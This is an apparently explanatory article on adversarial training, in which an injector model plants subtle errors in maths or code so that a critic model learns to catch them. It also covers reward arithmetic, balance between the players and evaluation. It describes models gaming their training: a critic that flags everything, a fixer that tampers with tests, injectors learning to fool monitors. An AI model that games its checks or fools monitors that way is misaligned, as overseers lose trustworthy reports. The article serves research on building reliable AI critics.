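# Balancing Error Injectors and Critics During Adversarial Training

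## What the injector and the critic do, and how each is rewarded

A critic is a language model that inspects a piece of work, such as a mathematical solution or a computer program, and reports whether it is flawed and where. Developers use critics to check other models' output. One way to train a critic is to set it against an injector, a second model that inserts a flaw into correct work. The critic is rewarded for finding the flaw, and the injector is rewarded if the critic misses it. If all goes well, the injector's flaws get subtler as the critic improves, and these subtler flaws make better training material. Researchers call this adversarial training, or self-play when both roles are trained from the same starting model.

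### Why insert errors on purpose

Paying experts to label the mistakes that models make anyway, instead of planting errors, is slow and wastes much of the effort. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, point out that many model-written answers contain no severe problem, so reviewing them does little for a critic. Reviewers may also miss the problems that do exist. Those in that OpenAI project had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of around fifty minutes to write one critique, yet they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than the models did. Mathematics is harder still, because an answer key lets anyone check the final answer but not the individual steps.

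Inserting flaws deliberately avoids most of this. Whoever inserts a flaw already knows what changed and where, and that knowledge provides the label. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then explain each bug in writing as if they had caught it in code review.

A model can do the contractors' job for the price of the computing, which largely removes the limit on volume. More importantly, it can learn from the critic's successes and adjust the flaws it inserts. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Their critic looks for claims that a source document contradicts or fails to support, and their injector writes such claims. In a control experiment, they froze the injector and kept the total amount of training the same. After one round, the critic's average score on eleven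 fact-checking tasks rose from 82.5 to 83.3 when trained against the frozen injector and to 83.8 when trained against the learning one. After the second round, the scores were 73.6 and 84.4. This is one comparison on one 4-billion-parameter model, but the fall of almost ten points suggests that the critic had overfitted to the frozen injector's flaws. If those flaws had only become too easy, its score should have stayed roughly the same.

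Replacing contractors with a model can also lose information about the flaw. A contractor vouched for every bug, whereas the work a model submits as flawed may still be correct. The flaw's location may also be unknown. In Yang and colleagues' game, the injector writes a whole false answer instead of editing a true one. Small models are poor at marking which passages of their own answers are false, so the critic's reward depends only on its verdict. In games where the injector can change only one step or a few lines, the location is still known.

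### One round of the game

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic, 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the game for step-by-step mathematics. Its rules are simple enough to make it a good running example. The injector, which they call a "sneaky generator", and the step critic both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

Before the game, the researchers fine-tuned each copy to imitate examples of its role. The examples drew on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 reasoning steps that people had labelled for correctness. The injector learned from about 13,000 examples of a correct step turned into an incorrect one, and the critic from about 21,800 short critiques. Chen and colleagues' claim that SPC does away with manual step labels therefore holds only for the game itself, because both models had already learned from human labels.

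A round then goes like this:

1. A solver model writes out a solution to a problem. The researchers keep solutions that reach the right answer and pick one step at random.
2. The injector receives the problem, the steps so far and the chosen step. It selects one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to match. If the original step expanded 2(x + 3) = 10 into 2x + 6 = 10, for instance, the injector might write 2x + 3 = 10.
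3. An automatic check decides whether the new step really spoils the solution. If it does, the step counts as a valid flaw and goes to the critic.
4. The critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, with nothing to show that anyone altered it. It writes a short analysis and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.
5. If the critic answers "incorrect", it gets +1 and the injector gets −1. If it answers "correct", the injector gets +1 and the critic gets −1.

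The injector also gets −1 when its step fails the check in point 3, so it gets the same reward for an obvious flaw as for no flaw. Other designs separate the two cases. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), the injector gets +1 for a flaw that fools the critic, 0 for a real flaw that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. With these rewards, an injector that cannot yet fool the critic still has an incentive to produce real flaws.

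SPC trains its injector and critic offline, playing and recording a whole batch of games before updating either model. The first batch gave the critic about 6,400 training samples and the injector 6,000. The injector's samples were split equally among alterations that did no damage, valid flaws that the critic caught, and valid flaws that it missed. In online training, which is more common in later work, the models keep producing new attempts as their weights change.

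### From rewards to training

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, a rule assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. This method is useful here because it doesn't require anyone to write down the ideal output, and nobody knows what the ideal subtle error looks like.

A raw reward is a poor guide, though. A critic that earns +1 on a blatant flaw has done nothing remarkable, and a critic that earns +1 on a flaw it usually misses has done something well worth reinforcing. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) deals with this by sampling several attempts on the same flaw and comparing them with one another. Those attempts form an attempt group. Each attempt's group-relative advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model toward that attempt,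 or away from it if the number is negative. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, write it out in the usual form, which is essentially

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the mean reward of its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (They add a tiny constant to σ so that the computer never divides by zero.)

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one flaw, and three of them are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a population standard deviation of about 0.87. Each critique's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is about +0.58 for each right critique and −1.73 for the wrong one, so the rarer result gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If only one critique had been right, it would have received about +1.73 and the three wrong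 ones about −0.58 each. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero.

The injector learns the same way, from groups of its own bugs. Choi and colleagues compare the rewards for four different bugs that their injector writes for the same programming task.

Not every system uses the full formula. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, subtract the group mean but skip the division, which would turn the example's advantages into +0.5 and −1.5. In SPC, Chen and colleagues also skip the division, and they subtract the average reward of all training samples instead of the group's. Since they keep right and wrong verdicts in equal numbers, that average is close to zero, so a right verdict counts for about +1 and a wrong one for about −1, whatever the flaw. (A further penalty keeps each model near its starting version.) They sample four critiques per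 flaw so that the data can include both a right and a wrong verdict on the same step. With such pairs, the critic's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled mathematical steps, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% in one round, compared with 75.0% without them. The difference is modest and comes from a single comparison, but it is in the direction one would expect from the group formula.

### Critics and fixers

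A good deal of the evidence about these games comes from a similar game in which the injector's opponent is a fixer, a model that has to repair the flaw instead of pointing it out. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one 32-billion-parameter model plays both parts. It breaks a real code repository, then tries to repair it, given the broken code and a set of tests. The fixer gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A critic's catch rate is the share of its attempts on valid flaws that find the flaw, and a fixer's fix rate is the share of its attempts on valid flaws that repair the flaw.

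The two sides' incentives conflict in much the same way in both games, since easy flaws favor the critic or fixer and hard ones favor the injector. But results from one game don't necessarily apply to the other, because critiquing and fixing differ in how easily a model can fake success.

Tests check a fixer's repair directly. A fixer can cheat mainly by tampering with the tests, which Wei and colleagues prevent by restoring the original test files before scoring. A critic can cheat far more easily. If it sees only flawed work, it can reach a catch rate of 100% by calling everything flawed without reading it.

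Bottman and Oblomkov observed this in a 3-billion-parameter code model that they trained to judge whether programs were correct or buggy. In one run, they showed it only buggy programs. Before the run, it called 80% of correct programs correct. By step 30, it called none of them correct. This happened even though the model earned nothing for answering "buggy" unless it also supplied an input on which the program actually failed. That requirement rewarded it for finding real failures in buggy programs but did nothing to preserve its accuracy on correct ones, which it never saw in that run. This was a single run without a learning injector, but the mechanism does not depend on where the bugs come from.

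Critics need correct work in their training data and a penalty for raising false alarms on it. SPC mixes in untouched steps from correct solutions. Juneja and colleagues make half of their critic's training steps correct, and Yang and colleagues balance their invented claims with answers that stick to the source document. Mixing in correct work does not remove the tradeoff between catching errors and avoiding false alarms, which predates trained injectors. Among the code critics of McAleese and colleagues, those that caught more real bugs also reported more imaginary ones.

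Fixers have a different weakness. If a fixer fails four times out of four, it has produced no working repair to learn from. If a critic misses a flaw four times out of four, the trainer still knows the right verdict and usually the location, because the injector's edit is on record, though a good written explanation of the flaw may be lacking. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for repairs to 47 tasks the fixer had failed this way by giving a stronger model four attempts at each. The stronger model solved 17 of them at least once, which left 30 with no successful attempt by either model.

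The original, unbroken code is often still available. Wei and colleagues keep a copy of it for scoring, so every bug in their game has a correct end state. That copy shows the result the repair should reach, but not the searching, editing and test-running a software agent might do to get there.

### What balance means

An injector and its opponent are in balance when each wins often enough for rewards to vary within a group of attempts, even if one wins more often than the other.

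The two models need not be the same size. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model to write persuasive wrong solutions, among other things, and a smaller one to judge them. The smaller model became harder to fool over the rounds, but it learned from solutions already labelled right or wrong rather than from game rewards, so this is only partial support. The two models also need not be equally skilled. SPC's critic began clearly stronger than its injector, and the first round still produced the six-point gain on ProcessBench.

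A 50% win rate is also not required. In the worked example, the critic won three times out of four, and every one of its critiques carried a usable signal. Nor does a 50% win rate guarantee a usable signal. If a critic always catches one half of the flaws and never catches the other half, its catch rate is exactly 50%, but its attempts on any single flaw are either all wins or all losses. Group-relative training would then give the critic no signal, while the injector could go on learning because its rewards would still differ between flaws.

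## Why learning stops when one side wins almost every time

An attempt group is silent when all its rewards are the same, because every advantage is then zero. A group with at least one win and one loss is mixed. As one side's lead grows, more groups are silent, and a short formula gives their expected share.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose a critic catches a particular flaw with probability p and makes G independent attempts on it. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Those are the only two ways for the group to be silent, so

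P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Groups Split* that this chance is highest at p = 0.5 for every group size and falls steadily toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Chance of winning one attempt (p) | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

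Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so the row for 0.05 also describes a critic that catches 95% of flaws.

Moderate imbalance does little harm. With eight attempts per group, a side that wins only one time in five still gets a mixed group five times out of six. The harm comes at more extreme win rates, and bigger groups don't really make up for it. At a win rate of p = 0.01, a thousand attempts contain about ten wins and yield nine or ten mixed groups, whether the trainer splits the attempts into groups of four, eight or sixteen.

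A single group in which the critic never catches the flaw is also weak evidence of how hard the flaw is to catch. A critic with a 20% chance of catching a flaw on each attempt will miss it on all four attempts in 41% of groups.

The variance of the rewards has the same optimum. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². It therefore peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.16 at p = 0.2 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. (Rewards of +1 and −1 make it four times as large everywhere, with the same peak.) But the variance is an average, so it doesn't show how abruptly the signal disappears. Ellison and colleagues point out that at p = 0.05 and G = 8, the expected spread of rewards is above zero even though about two-thirds of groups have no spread.

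The remaining mixed groups still provide a strong training signal. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for two-valued rewards. If a share q of the group's attempts win, each win gets √((1 − q)/q) and each loss gets −√(q/(1 − q)). With one win in eight, the win gets about +2.65 and each of the seven losses gets −0.38. The absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for an evenly split group, so a single win keeps about two-thirds of the full training signal. A group whose attempts all win or all lose provides no signal, even without dividing by the standard deviation, because each reward minus the group's mean is already zero.

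### Two players, two kinds of group

When one side wins every time, both sides stop learning, because each side's attempts all get the same result. If the critic catches every flaw, all of its attempts on each flaw win and all of the injector's flaws lose. If the injector always wins, all of the critic's attempts lose and all of the injector's flaws win.

The losing side is in the worse position. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups in which every attempt fails as the central problem, because they contain no success for training to reinforce. When every attempt succeeds, the model can already do the task. So when the critic wins every time, the injector is stuck, because it has no example of a flaw that gets past the critic. The critic then stalls too, because the injector isn't making harder flaws for it.

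When neither side wins every time, one player can lose its learning signal while the other keeps it, because each of the critic's groups covers several attempts on one flaw and each of the injector's covers several flaws. For example, if the critic always catches half of the flaws and never catches the other half, all the attempts in each critic group get the same result, so the critic has nothing to learn from. The injector still gets a signal because its groups contain both caught and missed flaws.

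The injector can also lose its training signal while the critic keeps learning. Suppose the critic has a 50% chance of catching each flaw, and each flaw earns the injector the share of critic attempts that missed it. Most of the critic's groups will contain both catches and misses, but the injector's flaws will all earn about the same, and any difference between them will be luck. In the injector-fixer game of Liang and colleagues, the fixer gets a reward for each repair attempt, while the injector gets one reward per bug, for a valid bug that qualifies as training material for the fixer. If four bugs in a group all qualified, comparing them would give the injector no signal, even though it was doing its job well.

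Two other things can keep the rewards in a group mixed when one side dominates, so mixed rewards don't prove that the game is balanced. One is invalid flaws. Juneja, Nathani and Wang penalize these more heavily than caught flaws, but SPC does not. With the heavier penalty, an injector facing a perfect critic can keep learning to write real flaws, but the rewards don't teach it to hide them.

The critic's attempts on a correct step also form groups, with p equal to one minus the chance of a false alarm on that step. A critic that catches every flaw may therefore still be learning not to raise false alarms. A trainer who pools all the critic's groups into one figure could mistake this learning for a sign that the injector is still challenging the critic.

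### A worked example from SPC

Chen and colleagues report win rates that make it possible to estimate how many groups were mixed in SPC. After one round of training, their injector fooled the critic that had also trained for one round only 13.2% of the time. It fooled the critic's starting version 32.5% of the time. With four critiques per flaw, the formula gives

1 − 0.132⁴ − 0.868⁴ ≈ 0.43

1 − 0.325⁴ − 0.675⁴ ≈ 0.78

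So at most about 43% of groups were mixed in the more lopsided game, and at most about 78% in the closer one.

These figures are upper bounds because the formula applies to the chance of winning on a single flaw, while a reported win rate is an average over many flaws. The formula is concave in p because its second derivative, −G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is negative. The average of its values at several points therefore can't exceed its value at the average point, so flaws with unequal win rates produce fewer mixed groups than flaws that all have the average win rate.

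The gap can be large. If half the flaws never fool the critic and the other half fool it 26.4% of the time, the overall win rate is still 13.2%, but only 35% of groups are mixed. If 13.2% of the flaws always fool the critic and the rest never do, no groups are mixed.

The same caution applies to comparing the two games. If half the flaws in the closer game never fooled the critic and the other half fooled it 65% of the time, only about 40% of its groups would be mixed, which is below the upper bound for the lopsided game. The closer game probably had more mixed groups, but the win rates alone don't prove it.

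In SPC, a group of verdicts that all agree can still provide a training signal, because the baseline is an average over all samples. Four right verdicts on one flaw, for example, can still receive positive advantages. The percentages here are the share of flaws that can receive both right and wrong verdicts.

### The same problem in generative adversarial networks

Researchers faced a version of this problem long before they trained language models as critics. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced a game between a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into fake samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. The generator learns by minimizing log(1 − D) on its fakes.

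Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. The generator's loss, log(1 − D), then saturates, meaning that small changes to a fake hardly alter it. Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the fake is real, usually computed by applying the logistic function to a raw score. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score has size D, so it is 0.5 when the discriminator is undecided and 0.001 when D is 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximizing log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same fake.

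In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied how the generator's gradient changes as the discriminator approaches perfection. Real and generated images probably each fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible images, and two such slices barely overlap. A perfect discriminator can then exist, and its output is flat around nearly every generated image, so small changes to the image don't change the output. They proved that, under these conditions, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the discriminator nears the perfect one. They also froze a generator at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. In the most extreme case, the generator's gradient fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

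The log D version keeps its gradient, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradient becomes unreliable. If the discriminator's small errors behave like random noise, the update is one noise term divided by another and has infinite variance. They concede that the proof assumes too much independence between the two terms. In their experiments, though, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse.

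A generator's gradient flows back through the discriminator, so the generator learns how to change each pixel to make a fake more convincing. An injector picks its words by random sampling. Kirchner and colleagues note that one cannot differentiate through that step, which is why they use reinforcement learning. The injector therefore receives only a reward for each finished flaw. It struggles to learn when it has too few wins to compare, whereas the generator struggled because its gradient shrank toward zero.

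An opponent that is far too strong stops the learner from improving, both in GANs and in injector-critic training. The log D trick used in GANs does not carry over, because it needs an opponent whose output varies from one losing sample to the next. A yes-or-no verdict has only two possible values, and applying a logarithm or any other formula to it still yields at most two, so flaws that received the same verdict still get the same score.

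Goodfellow and colleagues also warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may collapse onto a few outputs. An injector trained against a frozen critic plausibly faces the same risk. However, a generative adversarial network has succeeded when its discriminator can do no better than guess, an outcome that would make a critic useless.

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed a softer measure that reflects how far a fake is from the real data even when the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly. In Wasserstein networks, which build on this idea, the discriminator can be updated several times for each generator update. The nearest equivalent for an injector is a critic that gives a graded score.

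### Graded scores and their dangers

A graded score can rank flaws that get the same yes-or-no verdict. If a critic rejects three altered steps with 99% confidence and a fourth with only 60%, the verdicts alone give the injector four identical losses, but the confidence scores show that the fourth flaw came closest to fooling the critic.

Kirchner and colleagues use a score of this kind. Their verifier rates how convincing a solution is, and they subtract the average rating of the solutions written for the same problem in the same role. In the main version of their game, a wrong solution rated above average earns the "sneaky" writer the difference, and any solution rated below average earns −1. So even if the verifier rates every wrong solution low, the highest-rated ones still earn the most.

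A trainer can also build a graded score out of yes-or-no verdicts by asking the critic several times and using the share of misses. If eight flaws each have a 5% chance of fooling the critic, one verdict per flaw gives the injector a mixed group about 34% of the time. With four verdicts per flaw, at least two of the eight scores differ about 81% of the time. The extra variation helps only if the flaws differ in difficulty. These eight are equally hard, so the variation is due to chance and the injector would be learning from noise.

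Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two groups, one scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large, but after the division both groups have the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the scores are accurate only to within 0.1, the second group's ranking is meaningless, yet it affects training as much as the first group's.

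With yes-or-no rewards, the magnification is limited because the standard deviation in a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, finds that dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With averaged votes, the division can magnify a single vote by a factor as large as the number of voters. One of the study's training runs diverged under this scaling, but another, which also controlled the length of the model's lists, trained normally. The paper describes such large magnification as a worst case, not a typical one.

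Direct comparisons also favor dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that doing so improved results when rewards were graded and noisy but made little difference with yes-or-no rewards in mathematics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* found faster improvement without the division in its own diagnostic test. None of these experiments involved an injector, but the arithmetic is the same whatever produces the scores.

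Small bonuses on top of the main reward carry a similar risk. In Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, language-model agents performed simulated household tasks, earning 10 for success and a small extra reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When all attempts at a task failed, the bonus was often the main difference between them. If s is the bonus before scaling and λ is its weight, then the advantage in an all-failed group is

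λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels. Making the bonus ten times smaller therefore changes nothing, as long as it remains the main source of variation. In the household tasks, every run that kept the bonus and the division to the end finished with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. Removing only the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

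This work comes from one independent researcher, though the experiments were preregistered and the algebra is easy to check. An injector that loses every game could go wrong in the same way. If its reward includes a small bonus for short edits or tidy formatting, training will push it at full strength toward being brief and tidy.

### Wasted computing and real damage

By itself, a silent group only wastes the compute used for its attempts, since they produce no update. At p = 0.01 with eight attempts per group, 92% of groups are silent. Liang and colleagues found that 50 of their fixer's 63 groups were silent. But a model that receives no update doesn't get worse, and the trainer can resume once the opponent is better matched.

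However, most training recipes add other terms to the game's reward, often a penalty for drifting from a reference model and sometimes a bonus for keeping the model's outputs varied. These terms still update the model when the rewards provide no learning signal. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training tasks into six bands by how much the rewards varied within each group. The rewards' contribution to the update grew steadily with that variation, while the extra terms' contribution was the same size in every band and dominated in the lowest.

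They link this to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the problem it is given. Removing low-variation tasks from the updates improved performance across several kinds of task, which supports the explanation. For a critic, template collapse might mean stock remarks about carelessness that would fit any solution. If the reference model is the critic's starting version, a long period with little learning signal could also gradually undo what the critic has learned.

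When one side dominates, training can also overfit, even if many groups are mixed, because the remaining signal may come from a narrow set of flaws. Liang and colleagues sampled evenly across four programming languages, but their 13 mixed groups were concentrated in a few of their source tasks. A critic trained repeatedly on such a set may learn the quirks of those flaws instead of how to find errors in general.

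The choice of baseline also matters. SPC's baseline is an overall average, so a flaw the critic always catches can keep reinforcing the critic's existing response to it. This may partly explain why SPC's critic got worse after training on data from the 13.2% game, a decline that Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting.

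## Measuring which side is ahead

The first number to watch is the injector win rate, the share of valid flaws that the critic misses. It is hard to interpret alone because it can fall when the critic improves or when the injector gets worse. It can also stay at an acceptable level while the critic gets no better at finding the mistakes it will encounter in use. Logging a few other figures each round helps a trainer tell these cases apart.

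### What to log each round

| Measure | Bad reading | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Injector win rate, valid flaws only | Near 0% or 100% for several rounds | One side is too strong |
| Share of inserted flaws that are invalid | Rising | The injector is drifting away from real flaws |
| False alarm rate on correct work | Rising along with the catch rate | The critic is growing more suspicious, perhaps without growing more accurate |
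| Share of silent groups, for each side | Most groups silent | That side is learning little, whatever the win rate |
| Variety of flaws | A few kinds dominate, or old ones keep returning | The injector has settled on a few tricks |
| Accuracy on natural errors | Flat or falling while the game looks healthy | The critic is learning the injector's habits |

Invalid flaws can distort the win rate if they count as wins for the critic. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had language models set programming puzzles for one another. GPT-4o solved 20.8% of the valid puzzles, but its score rose to 32.2% when it also got credit for rounds in which the opponent's puzzle was invalid.

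Faulty validity checks distort the win rate in the other direction. If a harmless edit passes the check, a good critic will call the work correct, and the log will show a win for the injector. Suppose the injector appears to win on 13 flaws out of 100, but five of those 13 do no damage. Its real win rate is 8 out of 95, or about 8%. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs. Six of the 120 supposedly buggy designs had no logic error and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss. Because such cases are concentrated among the misses, reading a sample of the misses by hand is an efficient way to find them.

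The direction in which the share of invalid flaws changes is more informative than its level, because training can continue even when the share is high. In SPC, only 21.5% of the starting injector's altered steps passed the validity check, but 25.4% passed after one round and 33.6% after two. When Chen and colleagues left the failed alterations out of the injector's training data instead of using them as negative examples, only 12.1% passed after one round.

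Silent groups should be counted separately for the critic's attempts on flaws, its attempts on correct work, and the injector's own groups. It also helps to record whether each silent group was all wins or all losses. By the formula for mixed groups, up to 75% of groups of four should be mixed at a 30% win rate. If only 30% of the groups in the log are mixed, the flaws probably differ widely in difficulty.

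Variety is the easiest of these to measure badly. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) tracked a model that wrote questions for a solver, and found that nearly all the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, stayed flat throughout, but the loss showed up in the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds a comparison with questions stored from earlier rounds, which would expose an injector that returns to errors it used before. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that group-relative training tended to reduce the variety of a trained attacker's output.

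For an injector, it makes sense to compare only the edits, as Choi and colleagues do when they measure how similar two bugs are. Whole solutions differ from one problem to the next, so comparing them could make the injector's errors look varied even if it flipped a minus sign every time.

### Playing saved checkpoints against each other

Playing old checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) against new ones shows which side caused a change in the win rate. In SPC, the injector won 20.6% of games between the two starting models and 13.2% after both had trained for a round. From those two numbers, the injector seems to have got worse.

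Chen and colleagues also played other pairings. The number after each model is how many rounds it had trained for, and each cell is the injector's win rate:

| | Critic 0 | Critic 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injector 0 | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Injector 1 | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Injector 2 | 30.3% | 14.8% |

Each column holds the critic fixed, and each row holds the injector fixed. After one round of training, the injector gained about 12 points against critic 0, and the critic gained about 19 points against injector 1. Both sides improved, but the critic improved more, so the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues used these win rates to choose the opponent for their second round.

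The size of a gain depends on the opponent, though. Against critic 1, the same round of training raised the injector's win rate by only about 1 point. Gains in points tend to be smaller when win rates are already low, but that doesn't explain all of the difference, because training multiplied the injector's odds of winning by about 1.86 against critic 0 and by only 1.10 against critic 1. Most of what the injector learned seems to have worked only on the critic it trained against, so testing it on that critic alone would have overstated its progress.

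Injector 2's results show why the matrix should be read with the validity figures. Its win rate against critic 0 was slightly lower than injector 1's, even though it played its second-round games against that critic, but more of its altered steps were valid flaws. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all its attempts that produced a real flaw and got past critic 0. That share rose from 4.4% for injector 0 to 8.3% for injector 1 and 10.2% for injector 2, so the injector was still improving overall.

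The method predates language-model critics. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran a tournament among 20 saved generators and discriminators from one generative adversarial network. They included real images so that a discriminator couldn't earn the top rating by calling everything fake. Including correct work in a critics' tournament likewise stops a critic from winning by flagging everything. They converted the results into skill ratings like those used in chess, which let them skip many of the matches. They warn that a generator with little variety can still do well, because the discriminator judges only one sample per match.

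Ratings save computing when there are dozens of checkpoints, but with only a few, keeping the full matrix is safer. Standard Elo assumes that an improvement multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent, and SPC's injector did not improve that way.

A reasonable routine is to test each new injector against the current, previous and starting critics, then test each new critic on flaws saved from earlier rounds. An injector that is training well should improve against all three critics. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern when attacker and defender trained together, whereas attackers trained alone improved mainly against the defender they had trained on.

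### When false alarms look like progress

The win rate covers only flawed work, so it can't show whether a critic is winning by raising more false alarms. This limitation matters in Chen and colleagues' tests on human-labelled steps from PRM800K, which also supplied the problems for the game, and DeltaBench, which contains long solutions written by reasoning models.

| | PRM800K: errors caught | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted |
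|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 0 | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| Critic 1 | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| Critic 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On PRM800K, the critic caught many more errors after the first round, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The average of the two accuracies went up by less than two points, and their harmonic mean, which penalizes lopsided results, fell slightly, from 70.8% to 70.3%. In the second round, the critic caught fewer errors but became better overall. Someone tracking only the catch rate would have kept critic 1.

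Critic 1's extra rejections caught more errors than random rejections would have. If critic 0 had rejected a random eighth of the steps it accepted, it would have lost eight points on correct steps, as critic 1 did, but gained only about three on errors, compared with critic 1's 12. Still, some of critic 1's 19-point gain against injector 1 may come from a greater tendency to label steps "incorrect".

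On DeltaBench, the first round instead made the critic more lenient. A false alarm rate measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. A trainer should measure it both on the correct work used in the game, to interpret the win rate, and on the kind of work the critic will eventually review.

Mahmud's hardware reviewers show how far accuracy on buggy designs can diverge from accuracy on correct ones. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs, fewer than the 2.6% missed by one of the two most accurate reviewers, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct designs.

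A critic can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Mahmud found that 94% of successful detections named the real defect, but the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. If the injector's edits are recorded, a trainer can log a stricter catch rate that counts only the bugs the critic locates correctly.

### How many flaws a reading needs

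Every one of these rates is an estimate from a sample. For n independent flaws and a win rate p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the injector wins on 13% of 200 flaws, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 18%. This is precise enough to show that the critic is well ahead, but not to tell whether a change from 13% to 16% is real.

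Comparing two rounds takes more data because both readings are uncertain. A trainer needs about 230 flaws in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 23% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 820 for a rise from 13% to 18%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, does this calculation. By the same calculation, confirming the injector's 1-point gain against SPC's critic 1 would take about 14,000 flaws from each injector, so that gain may well be zero.

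Repeated attempts on the same flaw add less information than attempts on new flaws. If a critic makes four attempts on each of 200 flaws, treating them as 800 independent results gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The true standard error is between that and 2.4 points, depending on how strongly the attempts on each flaw agree. When Mahmud sampled three commercial models five times per design, all five verdicts matched on 93–94% of designs. Miller corrects for this agreement by averaging the attempts on each flaw and calculating the standard error from those averages.

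Four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often the critic catches an individual flaw. If it catches the flaw twice, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

Replaying the same flaws is a more efficient way to gain precision. If two critics review the same set, a trainer can compare their scores flaw by flaw, which removes much of the noise caused by some flaws being harder than others. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two critics' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a critic that normally catches each flaw 60% of the time could appear to catch them all, so its score would no longer reflect how it performs during training.

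One unusual round is rarely a reason to intervene. *RL-ADA* (2026) trained a customer-service agent against an adversary, and the agent's win rate dropped in the third and fifth matches, each time just after the adversary had trained. Such drops are expected when two players take turns training, but *RL-ADA* cautions that five matches with a variation of about 8 points can't establish much. Averaging over a full cycle of both players' updates removes this zigzag. Averaging three rounds of 200 flaws each also lowers the standard error from 2.4 points for one round to 1.4, although the average will lag behind any real change.

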